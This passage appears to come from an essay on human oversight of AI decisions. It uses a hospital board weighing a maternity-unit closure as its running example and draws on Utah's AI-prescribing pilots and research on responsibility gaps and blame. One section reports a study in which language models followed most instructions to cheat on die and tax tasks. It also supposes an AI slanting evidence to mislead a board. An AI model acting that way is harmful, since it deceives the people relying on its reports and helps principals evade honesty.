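In their model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, and an employee can propose one. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the boss learns it, the boss chooses. If only the employee does, the employee proposes a project and the boss accepts it. If neither knows, nothing happens, because a project picked at random could be disastrous. When the boss is informed with probability E and the employee with probability e, the employee's proposal settles the matter with probability

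(1 − E) × e

Suppose the hospital board is the boss and the AI is the employee. The board can check independently in 10% of cases, and the AI has a usable recommendation in 95%. Although the minutes would record a board vote on every decision, the AI's proposal would effectively settle 85.5% of them (0.9 × 0.95). The board would settle 10% itself, and in the remaining 4.5% nothing would change.

This result assumes that a board accepts any proposal it has not checked. In the model, this holds when the employee's interests are close enough to the boss's that accepting beats doing nothing. Suppose the board would agree with 90% of the AI's proposals if it had time to study them. If it accepts them all without checking, it gets nine proposals it would have wanted for each one it would have refused. Accepting is then the better policy unless a bad proposal does more than nine times as much harm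 as a good one does good. Members who approve recommendations they have not read may therefore be acting reasonably, given how little they can check, and telling them to be more sceptical would not give them more information.

If the board instead rejected everything it had not checked, the AI would decide nothing, and 90% of proposals would fail, most of them good. Boards can avoid both extremes by checking selectively. They can approve a change to the cleaning contract without checking it, but a proposal that could lead to deaths should wait until someone has examined it.

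Aghion and Tirole also identified a drawback of close supervision: employees make less effort to find good projects if their boss is likely to overrule them. An AI does not make less effort because a board checked its earlier proposals, so in this respect the board has less reason to limit its checks on an AI than on its own managers.

### What makes approval effective

Approval gives the members real authority only if they can tell when a proposal is bad and stop it. To do this, they need time, information that does not come from the AI, the power to refuse, and a record of their reasons. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

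The board's time limits how many recommendations it can check. Suppose it receives 40 a month and each takes an hour to check. In four hours, a member can check four of them, or 10%, as in the example above. If all five members check the same four, the board still covers only 10%. If each member checks a different four, the board covers 20, and the share that the AI settles falls from 85.5% to 47.5%. This works only if members trust each other's checks and know which cases are theirs.

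Extra time helps most where the AI is weak. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested policies that learn how to combine an AI's advice with human input, and lowered the AI's accuracy from about 80% to 70% and 60%. At 60%, and with no penalty for using people's time, the policies relied heavily on human input and were more accurate than the AI alone. When there was a penalty, the trade-off between saving people's time and being accurate was sharper. The evidence for this condition is indirect, because no experiment mentioned here varied only the time a board had for approval.

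The case for independent information is stronger. In the 2024 analysis, people improved on the AI mainly where they were better at the task themselves, as with the birds. A member who has read only the AI's report can check whether its argument is consistent, but is unlikely to notice that the winter ambulance times are missing. Asking the AI for a fuller explanation probably would not help much, and the board would learn more from the ambulance crews' logbook. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but they reported no matching gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

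People can have information and use it but still lack the power to refuse. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state immediately suspend a trial in which an AI renews prescriptions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) declined to suspend the trial and pointed out that the board serves in an advisory capacity, which meant the doctors had no formal power to stop it.

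Members who can refuse a proposal should be able to do so without unreasonable difficulty. If only dissenters have to justify themselves, as in the recruiting team that Lee and colleagues described, agreeing is easier than refusing. A hospital board could remove this imbalance by asking each member to write two sentences about why they accept or reject the proposal, including one fact that they checked. The argument for recording reasons rests more on cases like the recruiting team than on experiments showing that boards with better minutes make better decisions. The records would at least let the board check after a year whether its refusals had been wise.

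*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues for allocating authority in research according to demonstrated competence, with people still accountable, rather than keeping a person "ceremonially 'in the loop'". An institution that follows this advice has to decide how much competence an AI must demonstrate before people stop approving its decisions one by one.

### Utah's pilots and the gradual withdrawal of approval

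The medical board wanted to stop a trial in a state programme that has produced figures on that question. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together temporarily relax a state rule for one company. The board objected to Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Since October 5, 2026, another company, Nolla Health, has used AI to issue new prescriptions for acne.

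According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's system may treat only mild or moderate acne in adults, and only with approved creams and gels. It must stop or hand over the case if, for example, the patient is pregnant or the acne is too severe. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any time. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using the relaxed rules for any service that its approved proposal does not describe.

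Within those limits, human approval shrinks in stages:

| Stage | What the doctors do |
|---|---|
| First | Two doctors, working independently, approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. |
| Second | The AI issues prescriptions, and doctors review them afterwards, each week. |
| Third | Doctors review a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a reported side effect or clinical disagreement. |

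KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second about 500 more. The company can apply to leave the first stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a mandatory stopping point. After a critical failure or a severe side effect, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause the automatic prescriptions and return to full review by doctors.

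In the first stage, doctors can refuse each prescription. In the second, they can only correct it later, when the patient may already have started treatment. In the third, the AI decides within set limits, and nobody looks at most of the prescriptions. In all three stages, every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even if that doctor never saw it.

The first stage is more reassuring if it covers more cases. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The state set a longer test for Legion Health, whose AI also renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must first approve 250 requests in advance, with more than 98% agreement, and then review 1,000 more afterwards, with more than 99%. If they find no serious errors in all 1,250, the true rate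 is probably below 0.24%. The longer test is reasonable even though Legion's task is easier, because its drugs can do far more harm than an acne cream.

Agreement also differs slightly from accuracy, because doctors who see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion may sometimes agree out of deference. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Agreement would be more informative if the doctors wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's, as in the confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues.

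Random sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. With a 10% sample, a faulty prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed unless the patient complains. If the same fault affects 20 patients in a month, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Sampling may be good enough for acne, where a poor prescription usually means a few more weeks of spots.

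Critics think the approach is risky for other treatments. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes intermittent instead of continuous, and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the programme a "flawed regulatory playbook". The Utah Medical Licensing Board argued that a renewal is also a chance to notice that a patient needs a different drug, and that without this check some patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing answered that Doctronic's AI must ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

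The early results do not settle the argument. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctors sometimes disagreed with the AI, and Doctronic rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most. But every request still needed a doctor's approval, so these results reflect the AI and doctors working together. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

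The state has since tightened the requirement for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total and now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so that a good record with common, simple drugs no longer gives the AI more freedom with difficult ones. The medical board has also set up a working group that comments on new proposals before the state approves them, although it still cannot veto them.

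The hospital board could use similar stages for frequent decisions, such as where to station ambulances overnight. For the first two months, a duty manager would write down a plan before seeing the AI's and then approve one of them. If the two plans rarely differed in ways that mattered, the AI could place the ambulances itself, within the 50-minute limit, and the manager could review a sample each week. After any late arrival at an emergency, the manager would go back to approving every plan. Good results with ambulances would be little evidence of whether the AI should decide on closure, which happens once and is hard to undo. Utah's office is similarly less willing to pilot an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to reverse.

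## How much responsibility each participant has for the outcome

If a baby died in an ambulance on the way to the larger hospital, an inquiry would find that many people had contributed. Five members voted, managers wrote the papers, an AI estimated the travel times and a company built the AI. Everyone involved could blame someone else. Researchers have proposed several ways to work out who was responsible, some of which can be calculated. The results differ most for the person who formally approves an AI's recommendation.

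### Two kinds of responsibility gap

One of the two problems called a "responsibility gap" is the agency gap, which arises when the decider is not a moral agent, so blaming it makes no sense. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the best-known account of how machines create one. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can predict, even in principle, what a machine that learns will do, so neither can fairly bear the responsibility. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap. The machine itself could bear the responsibility only if it were a moral agent, and whether any AI could be one is disputed.

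The argument seems weaker than it first appears. A hospital that lets a learning system place its ambulances cannot predict each placement, but it can predict that some will be bad, and it chose to take that risk. It may not be to blame for a particular error that no reasonable check would have found, but it is still to blame if it adopted the system carelessly.

A procedural gap exists when, under the rules for deciding, no single participant could have changed the result. Hospital boards had this problem long before computers, and it can arise even when every decider is a competent adult.

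### How to find a procedural gap

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give a test for procedural gaps in yes-or-no decisions:

1. Draw the procedure as a tree. Each branching point is a moment when one or more people act, and each path ends in yes or no.
2. Work out who can guarantee what. A person has a strategy for an outcome if they can bring it about from that point on, whatever everyone else does. The easiest way to find these strategies is to start at the ends of the tree and work backwards.
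3. Follow the path that the group actually took. A person is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on that path, they had a strategy for the opposite outcome.
4. Look for paths on which nobody meets this condition. Those are the gaps.

One example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President authorises the launch, and two officers must then each turn a key at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. After a launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it alone. But if an enemy attacks and the President orders no counterstrike, nobody is responsible for the failure to strike back. The President could not have guaranteed a strike, since either officer might have refused to turn a key.

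That sounds wrong, and Naumov and Tao accept that the President is responsible in another sense, having seen to it that no strike took place. Their own definition adapts a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt himself rejected the principle, arguing that someone who willingly does something unavoidable can still deserve blame for it. An accountant who knowingly hides a safety problem and votes for closure can deserve blame even if the other four members would have closed the unit anyway.

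Naumov and Tao call a participant a dictator at a point in the tree if the participant has both a strategy for yes and a strategy for no at that point. Their main theorem is that a procedure has no gaps exactly when every path through it contains a point with a dictator. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship because earlier moves may settle who the dictator will be.

Half of the proof is easy. If the path contains a dictator, that person could have brought about the opposite outcome, and so is responsible.

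The other half starts from the earliest point, on any path through a gap-free procedure, at which someone can guarantee a result. If the chair could guarantee closure at that point but not that the unit stays open, she could go on to close it without ever gaining the power to save it. Nobody else could have saved it after that point, because she could already guarantee closure, and before then nobody could guarantee any result. The unit would have closed with no one responsible, which is impossible in a gap-free procedure. So the chair must have been able to guarantee either result, which makes her a dictator.

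### The board's vote

When the five members of the hospital board vote at the same time by secret ballot, no member can guarantee or prevent closure, because the others might outvote them. By this test, the vote always leaves a responsibility gap, whether the result is 5 to 0 or 3 to 2.

When members vote aloud in a fixed order, responsibility under the test can depend on the order of the yes and no votes. If the first two members vote no and the next three vote yes, closure passes and all three yes-voters are responsible, since each could have defeated it by voting no. If the first three vote yes and the last two vote no, closure also passes by 3 to 2, but nobody is responsible. This is a good reason to treat the test as a measure of who had power, not as a full account of who deserves blame.

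Under other definitions, a majority vote leaves no gap in responsibility. Douer and Meyer describe one that starts from how the others actually voted and measures how close a person came to deciding the outcome. The person's score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly in other people's actions, that would have made that person's vote decisive.

| Vote on closure | Other votes that would have to change | Score of each member who voted for it |
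|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 |

Three people can each have a responsibility score of 1, because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The scores fit the common feeling that a deciding vote carries more responsibility than a vote in a landslide. They also give a member who is nervous about being responsible a reason to join a majority that is going to win anyway.

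Naumov and Tao's test is still useful to a board because it identifies the people who cannot say "it would have happened without me". They apply it to a pattern they consider common in universities, where a dean avoids an unpopular decision by passing it to a committee. The dean may decide alone or let three colleagues vote. Under the test, the dean is responsible for every outcome, including those the committee chose, because the dean could have guaranteed either answer at the start. The committee members are responsible for none. Likewise, if the rules let the hospital's chair decide on closure herself or refer the decision to the board, she would still be responsible if she referred it.

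Giving the deciding power to an AI replaces a procedural gap with an agency gap. Suppose one board member is ill, the other four split evenly, and the board's rules let the AI break ties. The AI is then a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, and their theorem applies to artificial participants as well as human ones, so the procedural gap closes. But the AI is the only participant that could have changed the result, and nobody can sensibly blame it, which leaves an agency gap. If the chair had sole power to adopt or reject the tie-breaking rule, she is responsible, because she could have rejected it and settled the matter herself. If the board adopted the rule by majority vote, the procedural gap reappears in that earlier vote.

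### When more than one participant is responsible

A procedure can also make too many participants responsible. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao study this problem, which they call diffusion, using the same idea of a strategy. They warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame". The common arrangement in which an AI proposes and a person approves has both faults. Here is what happens if the unit can close only when the AI proposes it and the chair agrees:

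| What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|
| The AI does not propose closure, so the unit stays open. | Nobody |
| The AI proposes closure and the chair refuses. | The chair |
| The AI proposes closure and the chair approves. | The AI and the chair |

In some American colonies, an assembly passed bills and the English king could veto them, so both were responsible for every law he didn't veto. Naumov and Tao prove that when participants act in turn and know what the others have done, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion, where more than one participant is responsible for the outcome. With two participants, one must be a dictator from the start. A secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only by leaving nobody responsible.

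Diffusing responsibility is sometimes worthwhile. The missile rule makes three people responsible for a launch because each of them can stop it, and few people would want to simplify it. For an irreversible step such as closing a maternity unit, it may be worth requiring two people to agree, even if this leads to a later argument about blame. The empty row in the table is harder to defend, because if the unit is dangerous and the AI never raises the matter, the chair can do nothing about it. Letting her put closure on the agenda would solve this.

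The theorem about gaps also fails once there are three options, because a board can then have someone responsible for every outcome without giving anyone complete control. For example, the AI might rule out one of three options (closure, a shared night rota or no change) and leave the chair to choose between the other two. The chair is not a dictator, because she cannot guarantee any particular option. But she can prevent any one of them, so she is responsible for whichever one the hospital adopts.

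### What the decider could have known

Naumov and Tao add to this test the requirement that a responsible person also knew how to bring about the other outcome. In their example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks the wrong one. Bob had a winning strategy, which was to pick the other straw, but blaming him would be absurd because he didn't know which straw would win.

How this condition applies to the hospital's chair depends on which outcome is in question. She knows how to close the unit and how to keep it open, so if she can decide alone, she is responsible for the closure. But if the AI left the winter roads out of its travel times and she cannot assess its advice, the safe choice and the dangerous one look the same to her, like Bob's two straws. In that case, she would not be responsible for the baby's death.

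An approver who says she "couldn't have known" about a problem has an excuse only if no question she could have asked would have revealed it. Suppose someone died because of her decision, but she could have asked for the ambulance crews' logbook, which would have shown her which choice was safe. She then knew a strategy for preventing the death, which was to ask first and decide afterwards. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, she is responsible for the death even if she never asked.

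With this condition, the theorem no longer holds. A procedure is still gap-free if every path includes someone who can bring about either answer and knows how, but some procedures without such a person are also gap-free. Naumov and Tao could prove only that a gap-free procedure must always include someone who can bring about either answer and knows how to bring about at least one of them.

### Measuring a person's share

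These tests are mostly all or nothing. Douer and Meyer wanted a number that would show how much a person contributes to the results of a system they share with an AI. Their Responsibility Quantification model, ResQu for short, borrows the idea of entropy from information theory. Entropy, H, measures how uncertain something is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each possible value of Z. A yes-or-no result that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. If Z is the action finally taken, the person's share of causal responsibility is

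Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The Y terms stand for everything on the AI's side: the information it gathered, its analysis and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action taken once these are known. If the AI's side fully determines the action, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is 0. The share is 1 if the AI's side provides no information about the action. When the AI only classifies each case and a person decides, the formula simplifies to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the AI's classification.

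Take an AI that recommends moving an ambulance in half of all cases, and a duty manager who departs from its advice in a random 5% of cases. Moving and staying are equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 1. The manager's share is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

| How often the manager departs from the AI at random | Manager's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
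| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

Someone who follows the AI's advice 19 times out of 20 still has a responsibility score of nearly a third, because an observer who knows the advice cannot tell in which cases the person will not follow it.

A more serious problem is that the formula does not account for why the manager departs from the AI's advice. If she departs from it in 5% of cases, equally often for both kinds of advice, she scores 0.29 whether she has spotted errors or pressed the wrong button. A manager who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 1, and one who always did the opposite of what it advised would score 0. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system contains no internal noise, which lets them attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human.

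Random departures should count when the question is what caused the outcome, because a slip that sends the ambulance to the wrong village affects the patient. They should not count as evidence that a person was in control. Douer and Meyer offer their score as a measure of meaningful human involvement because they assume it requires some causal responsibility. A score near zero is therefore a warning sign, but a high score doesn't show that the involvement was meaningful. A hospital can tell corrections from slips by checking how often the departures were right. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, random departures will be right only about 5% of the time.

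The records must also include cases where the AI recommended doing nothing. If an approver sees only the AI's proposals to act and refuses 1 in 100, the AI's advice never varies in the records, so it explains none of the variation in the results. The approver would then score 1 despite approving 99 in 100 proposals.

### What the model predicts and what people do

In theory, a sensible person relies more on a better AI, so the person's share of responsibility depends mainly on how their ability compares with the AI's. Douer and Meyer measure ability by how well each can tell two kinds of case apart, such as targets and harmless objects. In their main example, the person's share drops below 20% once the AI is more than twice as good as the person by this measure. When the AI is more than three times as good, the person's share is close to zero, even though the person can override the AI in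 every case.

A difference in values between the user and the AI's designers can increase the user's share of responsibility. When the AI is three times as good as the user, the user's share is under 10%. It rises to between 40% and 50% if the designers weigh the two possible mistakes very differently from the user, because the AI's advice then no longer serves the user's aims.

The model also gives the same score to a person who must approve each action and a person who can only veto it, assuming time has no effect. That assumption matters for a board whose members may not read a proposal before the deadline.

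Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the predictions with the behaviour of 60 students. The students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was faulty. Faulty items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and half of the students had a harder version with more overlap. A red or green signal showed a classification system's verdict on each item. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one, gaining points for right answers and losing them for mistakes.

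| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except when students who judged poorly had an accurate system. These students contributed almost four times as much as they should have because they overestimated themselves. They would have done better by copying the signal, so a larger human share was a sign of worse decisions. A hospital that set its managers a target for overriding the AI could produce the same result.

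The students' ratings of how much they had contributed closely followed the measured shares, and they judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves.

### Responsibility for a single decision

The ResQu score is an average over many similar cases, so it suits ambulance placements better than a one-off closure. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person rather than the system. The other rates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time.

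In one worked example, a warning system reports a problem, and the warning alone puts the probability of a problem at 72%. The person has seen other evidence that alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person dismisses the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. By these measures, the person supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, so the decision was largely theirs. It was also reasonable, because even someone who acts correctly on an 8% risk will be wrong 8% of the time.

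Scoring a person's effect on the outcome separately from the reasonableness of their action would help an inquiry into the ambulance death, where hindsight makes every ignored warning look decisive. It also covers random departures from advice. A manager who overrode good advice by accident affected the outcome, but her action would score badly for reasonableness. However, the calculation needs probabilities and values for each outcome, and the people involved may disagree about both after a death.

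### Who people blame

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI that only assists. They gave 746 people a short story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching from the right. The versions of the story differed in whether the driver's AI assistant was on or off, whether it gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and whether the cars crashed. Each participant read one version and rated the responsibility of the driver and the AI on a 200-point scale.

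| Outcome | Change in driver's rating when the AI was on | Change in AI's rating when it was on |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| Crash avoided | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

Whether the AI used voice or vibration made no difference. After a crash with the AI switched on, participants still held the driver much more responsible than the AI, by 68 points. When the driver avoided the crash, they held the two about equally responsible. The AI received far more credit for success than blame for failure, even though participants described it as a tool.

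Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning device that had no AI. The device's responsibility rating did not rise when it was on. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, which they report as not significant. They conclude that only AI leads people to share out responsibility. The evidence for this is good for the device but weaker for the driver, because a fall of 17 points is not clearly different from a fall of 28. They also did not test a version in which the ordinary device helped the driver avoid a crash.

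A hospital board has weeks to decide, while a driver has seconds. But if people judge the two in a similar way, they will give the AI some of the credit if the closure goes well and give the board members most of the blame if it goes badly.

Feeling responsible is different from being held responsible by others, and neither guarantees that a person will be careful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted that they were responsible for the vehicle, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take back control. Similarly, a board member can sincerely accept responsibility for a decision without reading the file.

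### What people ask for when they delegate

Delegation may also change what people are willing to have done for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants to report ten rolls of a die. Each report earned from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so participants could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program using one of three methods. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same.

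| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing a rule, a person has to spell out the lie, such as "when the die shows two, report six", but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work it out. Köbis and colleagues think the dial lets people cheat without the discomfort of having asked for it. The last figure partly reflects the design, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

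In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. In the die task, they were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although obeying would have earned them money, but the models followed about 95% in the die task and about 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have long since been replaced, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The evidence on how vague instructions affect the people who give them does not become outdated when models are replaced.

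A manager who wants the board to close the unit faces the same temptation. The manager would have to be shameless to tell an AI to count every precautionary transfer as a safety failure. It is much easier to ask it to "make the strongest case for closure", and the AI might then count the transfers that way without being told to. If this misleads the board, the manager can say nobody asked the AI to do it. The board could guard against this by keeping the manager's instructions with the paper, so members can see what the AI was asked to achieve.

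Delegation can make people behave better or worse, and appointing a human agent can also tempt them to act selfishly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an improvement in a group game. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people who appointed human agents to share out money tended to pick those who would give the least away. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when a partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. How the task is set up seems to matter most, particularly whether people have to state what they want done.

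### The approver who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She found a pattern in which responsibility is assigned to a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

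Someone who approves an AI's decisions in name only risks being blamed for outcomes they barely influenced. If the duty manager who signs off the AI's ambulance placements departs from its advice in a random 1% of cases, her ResQu share is 0.08. By Naumov and Tao's basic test, she is still responsible for every placement she approved, because she could have refused it. If an ambulance arrives too late, the experiment with drivers suggests that people will blame her more than the AI. The doctors whose names appear on Utah's AI prescriptions run a similar risk.

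Whether the blame is unfair depends on why her share is low. It could be low because the AI is so much better informed that even a careful manager would rarely have reason to disagree, or because she never opened the logbook on her desk. Comparing her actual share with the share that the model predicts for a careful user would help to distinguish the two. If both shares are close to zero, the hospital has given her a role in which she takes the blame but has little influence on the outcome. If a careful manager would have had a share of 40%, she neglected her job, and the AI's involvement does little to excuse her.

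Neither ResQu nor the story about the driver gives a separate share to the people who designed the arrangement. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a rule that does, for an AI that settles the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. The person is responsible for a bad outcome if the AI flagged the case and a person working alone would not have avoided the outcome. Otherwise, the responsibility belongs to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism.

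Including the designer is an improvement, because someone decided how confident the AI had to be before it could act alone. The last part of the rule is less convincing, because it makes the person responsible for an outcome that, by the rule's own definition, they could not have avoided. This comes close to building a crumple zone into the method. It would be fairer to ask first whether the person handled the flagged case unreasonably.

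The hospital therefore has two defensible ways to treat its duty manager. It can give her the time, independent information and power to refuse that would make her approval real, then hold her responsible for how she uses them. Or it can stop asking for her signature and hold responsible those who decided to let the AI place ambulances by itself. If the board made that decision by majority vote, there is also a procedural gap, which the board could close by giving one named person, such as the medical director, the weekly figures on late arrivals and the sole power to suspend the system or keep it running. That person could not predict every bad placement, but would know how to stop the system and have the evidence to judge when.

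## Whether people must answer to those affected, and why

Suppose a hospital board lets a model decide whether to close the maternity unit, and the model closes it. The next winter, a baby dies in an ambulance. When the parents ask why the unit closed, the hospital replies that the model has a better record than any board and that no person made the decision. Most people would find something wrong with this reply. The parents might want a person to have made the decision, or they might only want a person to explain it and fix what can still be fixed.

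A person can answer for a decision without making it. The head of a laboratory, for example, answers for tests that machines carry out. At least five arguments support keeping people responsible, but some of them show only that a person must answer for the decision, not that a person must make it.

### Whether an AI can be a moral agent

The simplest argument for holding people responsible for what AI systems do is that only moral agents can be responsible. A moral agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgment. If AI systems cannot do this, the responsibility must lie with people.

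In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) accepts that many AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. In her view, they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, a midwife's claim that a 50-minute drive is too long has more force if she has made that drive with a woman in labour.

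Even if an AI cannot be responsible, it does not follow that a person is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a hurricane destroys a well-built house. The argument therefore also needs the premise that someone must be responsible whenever an AI makes a serious decision. The other four arguments are meant to supply that premise.

Even if only a moral agent can answer for a decision, a person would not have to make the decision. A hospital's emergency generator starts by itself in a power cut. People accept this even though the generator isn't a moral agent, because an engineer answers for it.

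### List's parallel with corporations

The claim that an AI cannot be a moral agent is also open to challenge. List points out that people already hold corporations responsible, although corporations are not human.

List argues that some groups really are agents. He defines an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Economists would struggle to explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent that pursues profit, and List takes this as a provisional reason to believe that the firm's agency is real. The same reasoning applies to states, but not to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. AI systems can also meet his definition.

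He then argues that a group's responsibility can exceed the combined responsibility of its members. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible could have made up for that shortfall.

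List sets three conditions for an entity to be responsible, because wanting to find someone responsible is not enough. The entity must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have access to the information those judgments require, and control its choices. A company can meet these conditions with the help of compliance departments and ethics committees. People can then present moral reasons to the company, and it can defend its conduct or change it.

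List sees no reason in principle why an AI running on electronic hardware could not meet the same conditions. Developers could program moral rules into it, which would make its behaviour easier to verify in advance. Or they could train it on many examples of good decisions, which might bring it closer to human judgment but would make its behaviour harder to verify.

He did not claim in 2021 that any existing AI qualified. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives have taken full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would ensure that victims receive compensation. Where nobody can realistically build a responsible AI, he suggested strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm, even if they are not at fault. Under this proposal, the hospital could not let today's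 models close the unit unless someone had first accepted liability.

People who knowingly operated, authorised or designed the system also keep some responsibility of their own. At the hospital, these would be the manager who runs the model, the board that adopted it and the company that built it. List does not think their shares always add up to full responsibility. He compares them to parents, who do much to shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults.

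The obvious weakness in the parallel is that corporations are made up of people. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a company such as Boeing can grasp moral matters because its members can, just as it builds planes through its members. List concedes that people make up a group but only design and operate an AI, and that it may be only because of its members that a group responds to moral reasons. He replies that the test is whether the entity as a whole responds to reasons, and that an AI might do so by some other mechanism.

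Suppose the hospital replaces its board members with AI models one at a time, while keeping the same rules, minutes and ethics committee. Whether the board is still responsible after the last replacement depends on whether its responsibility came from how it was organised, as List holds, or from the people on it. Existing corporations cannot settle this, because all the ones that people hold responsible have people in them. They show that a responsible agent can be something other than a single human being, but List also needs to show that an agent with no humans in it can be responsible.

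The dispute has narrowed since List wrote. A language model can now discuss the parents' objection with them and sometimes change its recommendation, which looks much like what he expects of a company. People still disagree about whether responding to reasons in this way is enough to make something a moral agent, or whether it must also understand and care about those reasons, which no conversation could prove. List's requirement that someone accept liability is useful because it works whichever side is right.

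### Reasons from someone who can be challenged

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that being responsible includes justifying one's actions to everyone they affect, with reasons those people can understand. Affected people have a right to this justification, and others can claim it on their behalf. People who act must take those affected into account even if nobody asks for reasons. The board would therefore have duties to women who will give birth in the district in 15 years, even though they cannot attend the meeting.

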